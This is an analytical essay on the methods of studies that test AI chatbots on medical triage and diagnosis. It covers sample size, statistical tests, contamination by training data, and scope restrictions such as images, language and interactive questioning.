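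The result for the least urgent cases has a similar weakness. ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessary care in 65% of responses for patients who could safely stay at home, but these patients came from only four scenarios. In one scenario, about a young adult with rectal bleeding, it did so in 31 of 32 responses.

The 16 variants were better suited to showing whether a detail changes the advice for the same patient. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline recommendation in 32 of 240 responses when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in 8 of 240 when nobody did. The team found no significant effect of race, but acknowledged that the interval was wide enough to include a clinically meaningful effect.

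When a reviewer asked whether the tool's stated confidence predicted its accuracy, Ramaswamy and colleagues found a weak but highly significant link across all responses. They could no longer detect it after accounting for the grouping of responses by vignette, since some vignettes were easier than others.

### What the reviewers and later tests added

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports with the article. One reviewer pointed out that only four of the 30 vignettes with a single correct answer called for the emergency department, and was concerned that a major claim was based on such a small sample. The reviewer suggested presenting the study as a stress test, which looks for weaknesses under demanding conditions.

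Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted that description and agreed that the emergency sample was small, but replied that the failures were "not ambiguous" and could harm patients. On 27 January they also tested the four textbook emergencies in the table, and all 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct.

Across all six emergencies, the rate of under-triage is 33 of 192, or 17%. Another scenario or two could change this figure again, so it isn't a better estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general. The four new scenarios can't establish that the tool is safe in textbook emergencies either. If we count their 128 responses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 2% on the under-triage rate, but the limit is 53% if we count the four scenarios instead and solve (1 − r)⁴ = 0.05.

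In the second round, the reviewer pointed out that asthma accounted for most of the failures and that the tool seemed to handle emergencies better than the article had first suggested. The reviewer also objected to the figure of 960 because the variants mostly made little difference to the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that these were not 960 independent clinical scenarios. They added that nobody had tested whether the failure extended to other acute conditions.

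The data give less support to another argument they kept, which is that if the tool under-triages 52% of emergencies when the information is clear, it is unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions real users provide. That may be true of the same asthma patient, but real emergencies also include strokes and allergic reactions, so 52% is not a minimum under-triage rate for emergencies as a whole.

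An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. In Medical Economics, the company argued that it had built the tool for conversations in which the patient can answer follow-up questions. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji* that the decisive test for such tools would be real-world triage.

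In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six other models, twice each. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the patient in 8 of 48 responses to emergencies (17%), and all 8 were for the asthma patient without test results. When the team rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the under-triage rate was 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

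These percentages come from the same two emergencies, so they are no better a guide to emergencies in general. They do show that the 52% was not a stable property of chatbots, because the figure changed so much on identical patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also noted that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes without the added details.

Their work illustrates how a small set of cases can mislead. In an earlier experiment with 17 scenarios, models scored 6.4 points higher on patient-style messages than on exam-style prompts (p = 0.015). With the 60 vignettes, free-text answers to patient-style messages scored 3.1 points lower than answers to the original prompts (p = 0.020). The researchers give several reasons for the reversal, including differences in the cases and in how they graded free-text answers. Both tests also counted each model-case pair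 as a separate observation, even though the models shared the same cases. The researchers acknowledged this and planned to correct it in a later version.

All these figures describe models from early 2026. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that free users now had GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI said this model performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests.

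### An F test on 29 vignettes

The same issue arises less obviously in Rao and colleagues' study of 21 models. They used an F test, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, to compare the models' PrIME-LLM scores. The result was F = 50.96 with 20 and 42 degrees of freedom, and a p-value below 0.001.

The degrees of freedom, 20 and 42, show that each data point in the test was a model's score for one run through the 29 vignettes. There were 21 models, which gives 21 − 1 = 20. Each model had three runs, which makes 63 scores, and 63 − 21 = 42. The variation within groups is therefore the variation between runs of one model on the same vignettes.

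The test shows that the models' scores differed by far more than one model's score changed from run to run, but not that the differences would reappear on 29 new vignettes. If each model repeated its own answers exactly in every run, the variation within groups would be zero and any difference between the models' scores would make F infinite, even with only one vignette.

Using new vignettes could change the results considerably. If a model's accuracy varied across vignettes with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average over 29 vignettes would have a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. The 21 models' overall accuracies span only 9 points. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when models take the same vignettes, since a hard vignette lowers every model's score, but the F test doesn't measure how much remains.

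The comparison between reasoning models and the others has the same problem. It used 33 scores against 30, but these came from only 11 and 10 models. Counting each model once would reduce the t statistic from about 10 to about 6. That is still far larger than chance would explain, so the reasoning models' advantage on these vignettes remains after the correction.

The article's question-level analyses partly address the problem. Rao and colleagues compared the accuracy of all the models question by question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that with two models, this method is equivalent to the paired comparison described above. The regression used to estimate the 4-point advantage of reasoning models (interval 3 to 5 points) also includes a separate difficulty level for each question.

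Because these analyses treat the questions as a sample, they give some evidence of how the models would do on further questions of the same kind. But each vignette has about nine questions on one patient, and a model that misunderstands the patient may get several wrong. As the article describes them, the analyses group responses by question, not by vignette. The regression also assumes that reasoning models have the same advantage on every question of a given type. For both reasons, the interval from 3 to 5 points is probably too narrow.

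The large gap between Grok 4 (0.78) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.64) would probably reappear on new vignettes. The order of the best models is much less certain, because many of the differences among them were not significant even by the article's own test.

### Six vignettes and 50 doctors

A small number of cases can also make a large difference hard to detect. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview six diagnostic vignettes from an earlier trial with 50 doctors. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors using conventional resources, such as reference works. A statistical model estimated the difference at 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9.

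The article describes the two as performing comparably because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a 40-point lead for o1-preview, and six vignettes were too few to tell whether there was no difference or a very large one. The result is better described as a probable advantage for o1-preview of unknown size.

The main limitation was the small number of vignettes and model answers, not the number of doctors. The 25 doctors in this group had completed 119 cases between them, but these all came from the same six vignettes, and o1-preview had answered each vignette only once. Another hundred doctors would have given a more precise average for doctors on those six vignettes, but would not have added any new patients or answers from the model.

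### What a few cases can establish

The same article reports a clear result from even fewer cases. On five vignettes about how to manage a patient, o1-preview scored 48.4 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, with an interval from 38.3 to 58.5. Chance variation in the answers cannot plausibly explain such a gap. Different graders might have been more lenient, but hardly by 48 points. The five vignettes therefore show that o1-preview did far better on those cases, but not how much its lead would vary across the rest of medicine.

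A few cases can also prove that a failure is possible. One missed emergency disproves the claim that a chatbot always recognises emergencies, whatever the sample size. Repeated runs show whether the mistake was a one-off. ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient to wait for a doctor's appointment in 28 of 32 responses, so that advice was not a one-off.

Proof of this kind holds only if the reference answer is correct. A doctor who reviewed the material for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. The five failures with ketoacidosis are less frequent but harder to dispute. In those vignettes, the laboratory results met the diagnostic criteria for a condition that needs emergency treatment, but ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

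The Mount Sinai team also learned that a striking result in one case can be a poor guide to others. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal laboratory results. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it suggested that laboratory results suppress the banner.

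At the reviewer's request, the team tested more patients, bringing the total to seven. For one of them the pattern was reversed, and the banner appeared in all 16 variants with test results but only 7 of the 16 without. For four others it never appeared. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the banner was unreliable, but that its appearance was not systematically related to the test results.

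## Whether the models had already seen the cases

The confidence intervals in the last section don't account for the possibility that a model was trained on the cases and their answers. Researchers call this prior exposure, or contamination. It could affect almost any study that uses published cases. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly because most developers don't disclose their training text.

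### From a web page to a remembered answer

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web. A case published in a journal can enter the collection through the journal's own site, a free copy elsewhere, or a student's notes. The collection contains little or no text from after a date called the training cutoff, so a case published before the cutoff may be in it, but one published later almost certainly isn't.

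A model does not store everything it was trained on. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) measured how often models reproduced 30-token passages of medical text (a token is a word or part of one). For LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, the rate was 1.3% on clinical guidelines but only 0.11% on the full text of journal articles. Extra training on medical text raised the rate on guidelines from 1.2% for Llama 2 to 10.5% for Meditron 7B, a medical version of that model. These models are small and old, so the figures don't carry over to ChatGPT, but they show how much word-for-word recall varies with the text and the training.

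Recalling a case is also different from having learned the disease. One model may have read hundreds of accounts of brucellosis and learned that raw milk, drenching sweats and a swollen testicle point to it. Doctors learn from published cases too, so this is a legitimate way to learn. The model would probably also recognise the disease in a shepherd who makes her own cheese and has a fever and a sore back. Another model may have stored only the vignette of the farmer with brucellosis and its answer, which would be no help with the shepherd. Both models would diagnose the farmer correctly, so the test score can't be used to tell them apart.

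Of the 36 *MSD Manual* vignettes that Rao and colleagues used in 2023, 34 were online by September 2021, ChatGPT's training cutoff, so the model could have seen them in training. But it got only about 72% of the decisions right, so it can't have recalled all the answers. Software that copies web text may have missed the answers because they are part of an interactive page.

### Cases from before and after the cutoff

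The usual check is to compare a model's scores on cases published before and after its cutoff. If memory helped, it should have done better on the earlier ones. With only two later vignettes, the 2023 MSD study could not make this comparison, but two of the studies on journal puzzles did. Their published percentages imply the following numbers of cases:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
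|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on online case challenges | 52.7% of 30 cases | 75% of 8 cases |
| o1-preview on NEJM conferences | 79.8% of 109 cases | 73.5% of 34 cases |

The GPT-4 figures come from the study by Eriksen and colleagues. Hagen reports that they took the comparison as a sign that the model's accuracy did not come from having the cases in its training data. The comparison is too weak to support this. GPT-4 did 22 points better on the cases it had probably not seen. Prior exposure can't explain a gap in that direction, so it must come from chance or from those cases being easier. If those factors can move the result by 22 points, they could also hide a sizeable benefit from having seen cases before.

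With only eight cases, two more misses would have lowered the later score from 75% to 50%, slightly below the earlier score. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 8 runs from about 41% to 93%.

o1-preview scored about 6 points higher on the earlier cases than on the later ones, which is consistent with prior exposure, but Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.59). The percentages correspond to 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones, which add up to the published total and reproduce the p-value. By the simple formula, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 23 points, so exposure may have raised the score on the earlier cases by 20 points or not at all.

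The non-significant result offers little reassurance because the test was unlikely to detect a real effect. Suppose o1-preview's true accuracy was 80% on the earlier cases and 70% on the later ones. With 109 and 34 cases, a comparison would find a significant difference only about one time in five. Raising that chance to the usual 80% would require roughly 290 cases in each group. The conference series supplies about 38 suitable cases a year, so collecting enough later ones would take more than seven years, and the model would be out of use by then.

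Memorisation can also add little to the score of a model that already does well. Suppose o1-preview would solve 74% of the conferences without prior exposure, and that it had memorised the answers to a quarter of the earlier ones. Memorisation would help only with the 26% of that quarter it would otherwise have missed. That would add 0.25 × 26%, or 6.5 points, and raise its score on the earlier conferences to about 80%. These scores almost exactly match the published figures. The published figures are also compatible with no memorisation, but a great deal of it could produce a gap that looks negligible.

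The comparison could also mislead because the later cases may be harder or easier than the earlier ones, and adding more cases would not fix this. A team could check for a difference in difficulty by giving both groups to doctors who had not read any of the cases, or to a model whose training cutoff came before all of them.

The later cases are more useful on their own. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 25 of the 34, which gives an interval from about 57% to 85%. Since the model had almost certainly not read these cases, it can probably list the right diagnosis for more than half of such conferences without having seen the answers. The near-repeat of the GPT-4 test on 75 conferences gave a similar result. The researchers used cases from January 2022 onwards to avoid overlap with the training text, and GPT-4 still listed the right diagnosis in 68% of them. So prior exposure can't explain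 most of these models' success, although it may have added to it.

### Cases that nobody has published

When cases have been kept private, there is no need to check whether they were published before a model's training cutoff. The six diagnostic vignettes that Brodeur and colleagues gave to o1-preview come from a 1994 comparison of four diagnostic programs, and researchers have kept them out of public view so that no one could memorise them. o1-preview's median score was 97%, and GPT-4's was 92%. Recall is very unlikely to explain either score.

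We can't use these scores to measure how much prior exposure helps on published cases. They include points for supporting evidence and next steps as well as for the diagnosis, so the difference between 97% and o1-preview's 78% on the conferences has no clear meaning. Private cases may also become public. In 2024, a paper on the trial that used these vignettes with doctors printed one as an example. This was after o1-preview's cutoff of October 2023, but a newer model's training data could include it.

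### Asking a model to finish the text

Researchers can also test for memorisation directly, by giving a model the beginning of a text and checking whether it produces the rest. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) did this with published case reports in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They supplied the title and first sentence, asked for the second, and found no exact matches in the cases they reviewed.

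A model may reproduce parts of a medical record it has never seen, because medical writing is full of stock phrases. *EarlyDx* (2026), a diagnostic test built on MIMIC, a widely used research database of hospital records, included a control for this. The researchers cut radiology reports in the middle of the findings, asked each model to continue, and compared the continuation with the real ending and with a randomly chosen report. Two commercial models matched a small fraction of the ten-token sequences in the real endings and none in the random reports. The longest match was twelve tokens, which a standard reporting template could also produce. The researchers concluded that these results neither established memorisation nor ruled out prior exposure.

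They added that no test of this kind can rule out that a model was influenced by text it cannot repeat. A model might, for example, retain a diagnosis but not the wording of the case. Their results for diagnoses that the supplied text does not state are therefore more informative. A model that had memorised the patients' records should be able to name these diagnoses, and the models did very badly on them.

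The most thorough recent test covers current reasoning models, though it uses exam questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to finish it exactly as it appears in the named collection. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions were close to word for word, compared with 4 when the prompt did not name the collection. Naming the collection did not make the completions more similar to the originals on average.

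The same study also tested whether models could reconstruct a question from its four answer options alone. The best model did so for 26.8% of 2,576 questions and the weakest for 9.3%. Accuracy averaged 88.4% on questions the models could reconstruct and 81.0% on those they could not. Memory may have raised the scores, but there are two other possible explanations for the difference.

Answer options often give the question away, so a model can reconstruct a question it has never seen. Someone who sees "brucellosis, Q fever, tuberculosis, lymphoma" can guess that the question concerns a patient with a long fever. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a language model inspect 120 successful reconstructions in two separate passes. Both passes rated 107 of them as possible to infer from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail from the original. However, the prompt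 had asked for short questions without invented patient details, so the models had little chance to show that they remembered any. The gap of 7.4 points could also arise because easy questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer, so it is not an estimate of what prior exposure adds.

Failing to reconstruct a question doesn't prove that a model had never seen it. Each model answered between 56% and 71% of all questions correctly but could not reconstruct them. Nananukul and Kejriwal took this as a sign that familiarity does not account for most of the score. That is probably right, but a model could have memorised the answer to a question without being able to reconstruct the question from its options.

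### Changing the right answer

Another approach is to alter a question so that its original answer is wrong. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a public collection based on the American medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct, 68 usable questions remained. Six models answered both versions, and the table shows three of them.

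| | Original questions correct | Altered questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 of 68 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (96%) | 54 of 68 (79%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 (81%) | 29 of 68 (43%) |

The other three models lost between 18 and 25 questions each. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the fewest. Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. In their view, the drop suggests that the models match familiar patterns instead.

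Even if that is right, the fall is poor evidence that the models had memorised these questions. A model that had memorised the wording of the correct answer could have chosen "None of the other answers" because that wording was missing. A model that had memorised only the letter would also have been right if this option took the correct answer's place in the list, as the description of the method suggests. The results fit better with a general tendency to pick a plausible option from the list.

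The altered questions may also be harder, because a candidate who could normally choose the best option without being sure that the others are wrong now has to reject all of them. If the farmer's question asks for the most likely diagnosis and brucellosis is no longer listed, Q fever is the best of the remaining diseases, and a sensible doctor might choose it. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so we don't know how far human scores would have fallen.

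Shuffling the answer options avoids this objection because it leaves the medical content and the difficulty unchanged. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on four collections of exam questions (five in the later journal version). They shuffled the options in questions that the models had already answered correctly and checked whether the models still answered correctly. The five large models, including OpenAI's o1, mostly did. The three small models changed their answers much more often, which suggests that they had partly relied on remembering which letter was correct. They were more consistent when the researchers turned the same questions into true-or-false statements, so they seem to have had much of the medical knowledge as well.

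Shuffling can't detect memory of an answer's wording, since the wording stays the same. When Wen and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above", every model became substantially less consistent, including the large ones that had done well under shuffling. When the prompt told the models to answer "None of the above" if no option was right, but didn't list it as an option, most gave that answer less than 40% of the time. The researchers expected people to do well on such questions but did not test any. They also acknowledged that people learn exam strategies that would make them inconsistent if "None of the above" appeared beside the correct answer.

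Some newer tests make several changes at once. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a system that takes the MedQA questions a model gets right and tells the model that more than one option may now be correct. The system then makes further changes, such as replacing the right answer with a negation or adding three sentences that make a wrong answer more tempting. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but a model that had never seen the questions could also do worse on the changed versions, so a lower score would not show that a model had relied on memory.

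Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the multiple-choice options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and all 12 models did significantly worse. A model that had memorised the wording of the answers could still have written them without the options, so the result counts against memorised wording as the source of most of the multiple-choice score. It also shows how much the options had helped, whether by prompting recall or by letting the models rule out wrong answers.

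A team could separate memory from difficulty by making the same alterations to newly written questions that no model had seen. If scores fell just as far on those, memory of the old questions could not be the reason. A much larger fall on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty would make prior exposure a far more convincing explanation.

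## What the studies leave out and how much it changes the score

A model cannot have memorised a newly written case, but its score still depends on how the researchers run the test. They decide which facts the model receives, in what language and form, and which of its features to switch on. Scope restrictions are the choices that limit what a study tested. Most have good practical reasons, but each one rules out a claim that readers might like to make. The last column of the table compares the test with ordinary use.

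| Restriction | What the study cannot claim | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| No images | That the model can read a scan, slide or photograph | Unknown; depends on whether the text describes the image |
| No long cases | That it can find what matters in a thick hospital record | Probably raises it |
| Only cases with a definite answer | That it can handle patients whose illness nobody can name | Unknown |
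| All the facts supplied at once | That it would have asked for them | Usually raises it |
| English only | That it works equally well in other languages | Raises it slightly or not at all |
| One prompt | That another wording would give the same result | Unknown |
| One run | That it would give the same answer again | None on average, but hides variation |
| Default settings, or optional reasoning off | How well the model does at its best | Probably lowers it |
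| No web search | How well a product that can search does | Probably lowers it |
| One model version on one date | How well a later version does | Usually lowers it, with exceptions |

Some of these effects are plausible but untested. Researchers have tested others by running the same cases with and without the restriction, and the results sometimes contradict what one would expect.

### Excluded cases

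When a team reports how many cases it dropped, readers can work out the most that the exclusions could have changed the score. If the team drops a share *e* of the cases and the model scores *p* on the rest, its score on the full set must lie between these limits:

(1 − *e*) × *p* and (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e*

The lower limit assumes that the model would have failed every excluded case, and the upper limit assumes that it would have solved them all. Kanjee and colleagues excluded six conferences because of their length. Including them could have moved GPT-4's score from 64% to anywhere between 59% and 67%. The 300 conferences in *AI Consilium* came from a set of 310, after earlier researchers removed ten that were too long or had no definitive diagnosis. Including those ten could have changed a score of 60% by only a point or two. The gap between the limits always equals *e*, the share of cases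 excluded. In the INTERNIST-1 test, the team excluded 23 of 42 cases, so the limits are 55 points apart.

This calculation can't include patients who never reached the journal because they were never diagnosed. When Buckley and colleagues tested CaBot on patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, 46 still had no established diagnosis. CaBot named the diagnosis or gene that the network suspected for 33 of them (72%), compared with 50% for patients with established diagnoses. CaBot and the network's experts could both be wrong, so including unresolved cases can raise a score without anyone knowing whether the answers are right.

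### Images

In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), Google's test on 302 conferences, the researchers supplied neither the admission images nor the tables of laboratory results, although the text sometimes described what they showed. How much this handicaps a model depends on how much of the missing information is in the text.

In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023), Buckley, Diao and colleagues tested how a model's score changes when the image or text is left out. They used the NEJM Image Challenge, an online quiz that shows a medical image with a question and five possible answers. GPT-4V Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, answered 63% of 945 challenges correctly with image and text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone. The journal's readers, who had both, got 49% right.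 Some questions consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and the model often refused to answer these without the image. Refusals counted as mistakes. On the most informative questions, the model did equally well with and without the image.

Recent challenges have more text than old ones. On the 308 published from 2018 onwards, the model's score works out at about 80%, while the readers' stayed near 50%. A team that used only recent challenges would have found the model about 30 points ahead of the readers, compared with 13 on the full set.

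The same researchers also tested two versions of GPT-4V on 69 NEJM conferences. Adding the images to the text either lowered the scores or made no difference. In a conference, a radiologist usually describes the scan in words, so the model already has an expert's reading of it. A text-only test of this kind may therefore overstate how well a chatbot would do if it had to read the scan itself.

These models were from 2023, and newer ones may use images better. In the 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, several recent models did better on questions with images than on questions without them, Gemini 3.0 Pro by 9 points. But the two sets contained different questions, so the ones with images may have been easier. To find out whether the images helped, the team would have had to test the same questions with and without them.

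### Languages other than English

English accounts for about 43% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, while French, German and Japanese each account for far less. A model trained mostly on English might therefore be worse at diagnosing a patient when the doctor describes the case in French.

In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) compared five models' answers in French and English, using 180 vignettes that two general practitioners wrote in French and translated into English. Each model answered every vignette once in each language. The two doctors marked the answers out of 18, with 3 points for the diagnosis and 15 for the reasoning and its expression.

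| | Average advantage of English (points out of 18) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.17 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.28 to 1.28 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
| o3 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 |

The four significant gaps were between 2% and 5% of the scale, and most of the loss was in the written reasoning. Only Llama's diagnoses were significantly worse in French, with 63% getting full marks compared with 68% in English. o3's median score was 18 out of 18 in both languages, which left little room for a difference to show. The markers knew which language they were reading, so their expectations may have affected the marks for style and structure.

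A much larger test found even less difference. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages*, turned 4,967 published cases of genetic disease into short descriptions in nine languages. GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis first in 19.8% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.5% in the other eight languages. The lowest figure, for Japanese, leaves out 255 cases in which GPT-4o gave no usable diagnosis. Counting those as failures lowers it to 16.0%.

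The descriptions were lists of standard medical terms in fixed sentences, and GPT-4o had to answer in English. The test therefore shows that the model recognised the terms in nine languages, but not that it would understand a patient's own account in Turkish. For widely used languages, an English-only study probably overstates performance by a few points at most. Neither experiment covered a language with little text online, for which Bazoge and colleagues expect larger gaps.

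### Narratives and lists

An NEJM conference presents a patient's story in order and in good prose, which hospital notes rarely do. Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024) estimated in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* that writing such an account from ordinary records would take many hours, if not days. To test how much GPT-4 depended on the narrative, they used software to turn 75 conferences into lists of findings.

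The software picked out terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of patients' abnormalities. It arranged them by time and noted which abnormalities the doctors had ruled out. For the farmer with brucellosis, the list would contain the fever, sweats, back pain and swollen testicle. It would probably leave out that he drank goat's milk, because that is not an abnormality.

GPT-4 included the correct diagnosis in 29 of the 75 cases (39%) when given the original narrative, and in 8 (11%) when given the list. Reese and colleagues then added medical history, family history, treatments and missed laboratory findings to the list by hand. A later GPT-4 got 10 right with this version, still fewer than it got from the narratives.

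The lists left out some facts from the narratives, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 did worse because those facts were missing or because the prose was. Separating the two explanations would require a list containing every fact in the narrative. Either way, a score on polished case reports probably overstates how well the same model would do with a list that a hospital computer could produce.

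Even the narrative score was well below the 64% that Kanjee and colleagues reported. Reese and colleagues supplied only the section by the first doctor to speak and left out later sections, such as the radiologist's description of the scans. This may explain much of the difference.

### When the model has to ask

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned 2,000 vignettes into conversations to measure how much models gain from receiving all the facts at once. A second language model played the patient and used the vignette to answer questions in everyday words. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with and without four possible diagnoses to choose from.

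| What GPT-4 received | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| The complete vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A summary of its conversation with the patient | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The conversation itself | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's opening complaint | 52.0% | 13.3% |

The summary contained only what the patient had revealed, rewritten as a single paragraph. GPT-4 scored lower on it than on the complete vignette, by 15 points with options and 21 without, which gives an idea of how much accuracy it lost because facts never came out. It scored lower still on the conversation, where the facts were scattered over many messages, but only by another 4 points with options and 1 point without, so most of the loss came from missing facts.

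Some of those facts may have been missing because of the prompt. It told GPT-4 to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, but did not mention examination findings or test results, which exam vignettes often include as well.

Chiu and colleagues also let models request examinations and tests, and found a similar drop in accuracy with newer models and about a thousand published case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top-1 accuracy was 69% when it was given the full information and 35% when it had to request it. The figures were 63% and 32% for o4-mini, and 61% and 23% for DeepSeek-R1.

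The problem persisted in October 2026. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases that it could diagnose from the complete record. When it had to request the facts, it diagnosed 33% correctly after three requests and 53% after twelve. Ling also showed the model each whole case without the diagnosis and asked it to pick the most useful facts. The first three it chose were enough for a correct diagnosis in 74% of cases.

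That 74% is not a fair target for a model or a doctor, because anyone who has seen the results knows which test mattered. But GPT-5.5 also wasted many of its requests, with a quarter returning a fact it already had and another 16% matching nothing in the case. Letting it choose requests from a menu did not raise its accuracy, so unclear wording can't explain the gap.

A July 2026 study by Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, used harder cases and many more models. It tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases that a specialist had newly written. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to the final genetic results. In every round, a model could request one item at a time until it committed to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 68.1% overall, and the average was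 56.3%.

The 68.1% averages separate marks for the diagnosis, the list of alternatives and the treatment, so it is not the share of patients whom the model diagnosed correctly. The marking was also strict. In the last round, 42% of the diagnoses from all models were fully correct, 47% were partly correct and 12% were wrong. In one case, models that recognised acute myeloid leukaemia got only half the credit because they did not give its full subtype and risk group.

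The models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last. Those that requested more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues concluded that the main weakness was a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Their experiment can't separate the two, because they did not also test the models on the complete cases. A model that knows more about leukaemia will also know better which genetic test to request. The comparisons by Johri, Chiu and their colleagues are stronger evidence, because each model diagnosed the same cases both with complete information and when it had to ask for it.

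An interactive test can be easier than a written case if it gives the model access to more information. In Microsoft's exercise with the Gatekeeper, o3 reached the correct diagnosis in 79% of cases. When it had received the full presentation, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 60% of conferences. The cases and grading differed, but in Microsoft's exercise o3 could also order tests that the published case never mentioned.

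### Prompts, settings and versions

Rewording a prompt can change a score considerably, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found with their emergency vignettes. Adding an opinion can change it even more. In the Image Challenge experiment, Buckley and colleagues took the 348 challenges that GPT-4V Turbo had solved from the image alone and added a wrong suggestion from an imaginary colleague, and accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. A study with one neutral prompt therefore can't show how well a model performs when a doctor includes a theory with the symptoms.

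Some teams now design their tests to measure variation between runs. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used 61 NEJM cases to test the model alone, after an expert's comments and after misleading comments. The researchers ran every case 20 times in each condition and averaged the results by case, so they could measure both the effect of the comments and the variation between runs.

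Settings and dates also limit a result. In 2026, Rao and colleagues kept web search and optional reasoning off so that the models worked under similar conditions, and they described the results as baseline performance, not the best the models could achieve. The "reasoning-optimized" group probably included models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that ran without their optional reasoning.

The high failure rate on differential diagnosis therefore applies only to those models with search and longer reasoning turned off. These features might have prevented some of the errors, but the result doesn't show whether they would have solved the problem. Finding out would require testing the same vignettes on the product as people use it.

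The same reasoning applies to final diagnosis, where the models did much better but had been given the test results in a tidy vignette. Even with search switched on, doing well on this task would not show that the models could order the right tests or cope with a confused account.

Rao's team finished its analyses in December 2025 and published them in April 2026. The newest models it tested included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. By July, Braitsch and colleagues were reporting on Claude Opus 4.6, and by October Ling was using GPT-5.5. Developers have since replaced the models in Rao's study, so its figures also can't establish how well a current model performs.

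Newer versions of a model usually do better, but not on every test. Reese and colleagues gave the same 75 narratives to two versions of GPT-4 eight weeks apart. The older version included the correct diagnosis in 29 cases and the newer one in 19 (16 elsewhere in the article). The researchers had not measured how much the answers varied from run to run, so part of the drop may be due to chance. Johri and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral, a small open model. The newer one scored almost 20 points higher on complete vignettes with four answer options, but 1.5 points lower in conversations without options.

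### How to argue the direction of a bias

To tell whether a restriction makes a model look better or worse than it would be in practice, we need to know what would replace the missing part. A test that gives a chatbot a radiologist's report instead of the images may be quite realistic if a hospital wants the chatbot to advise doctors who already have such a report. But if patients will upload their own scans, the same test overstates how well the chatbot would do, because a radiologist has already interpreted the images for it.

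When a model is tested on a published case with web search on, it may find the article with the answer, so the test could greatly overstate what the model can do. For a real patient there is no such article, and search can supply only general medical knowledge, so switching it off removes a legitimate aid.

The size of that handicap depends on the task. With its search tool, CaBot found the correct source for a medical claim in 54% of attempts, compared with 27% for o3 alone. The gap was much smaller across all the text tasks in CPC-Bench, where CaBot scored 81% and o3 scored 76%. Buckley and colleagues included this literature task in the average, so the benefit for diagnosis may be smaller still.

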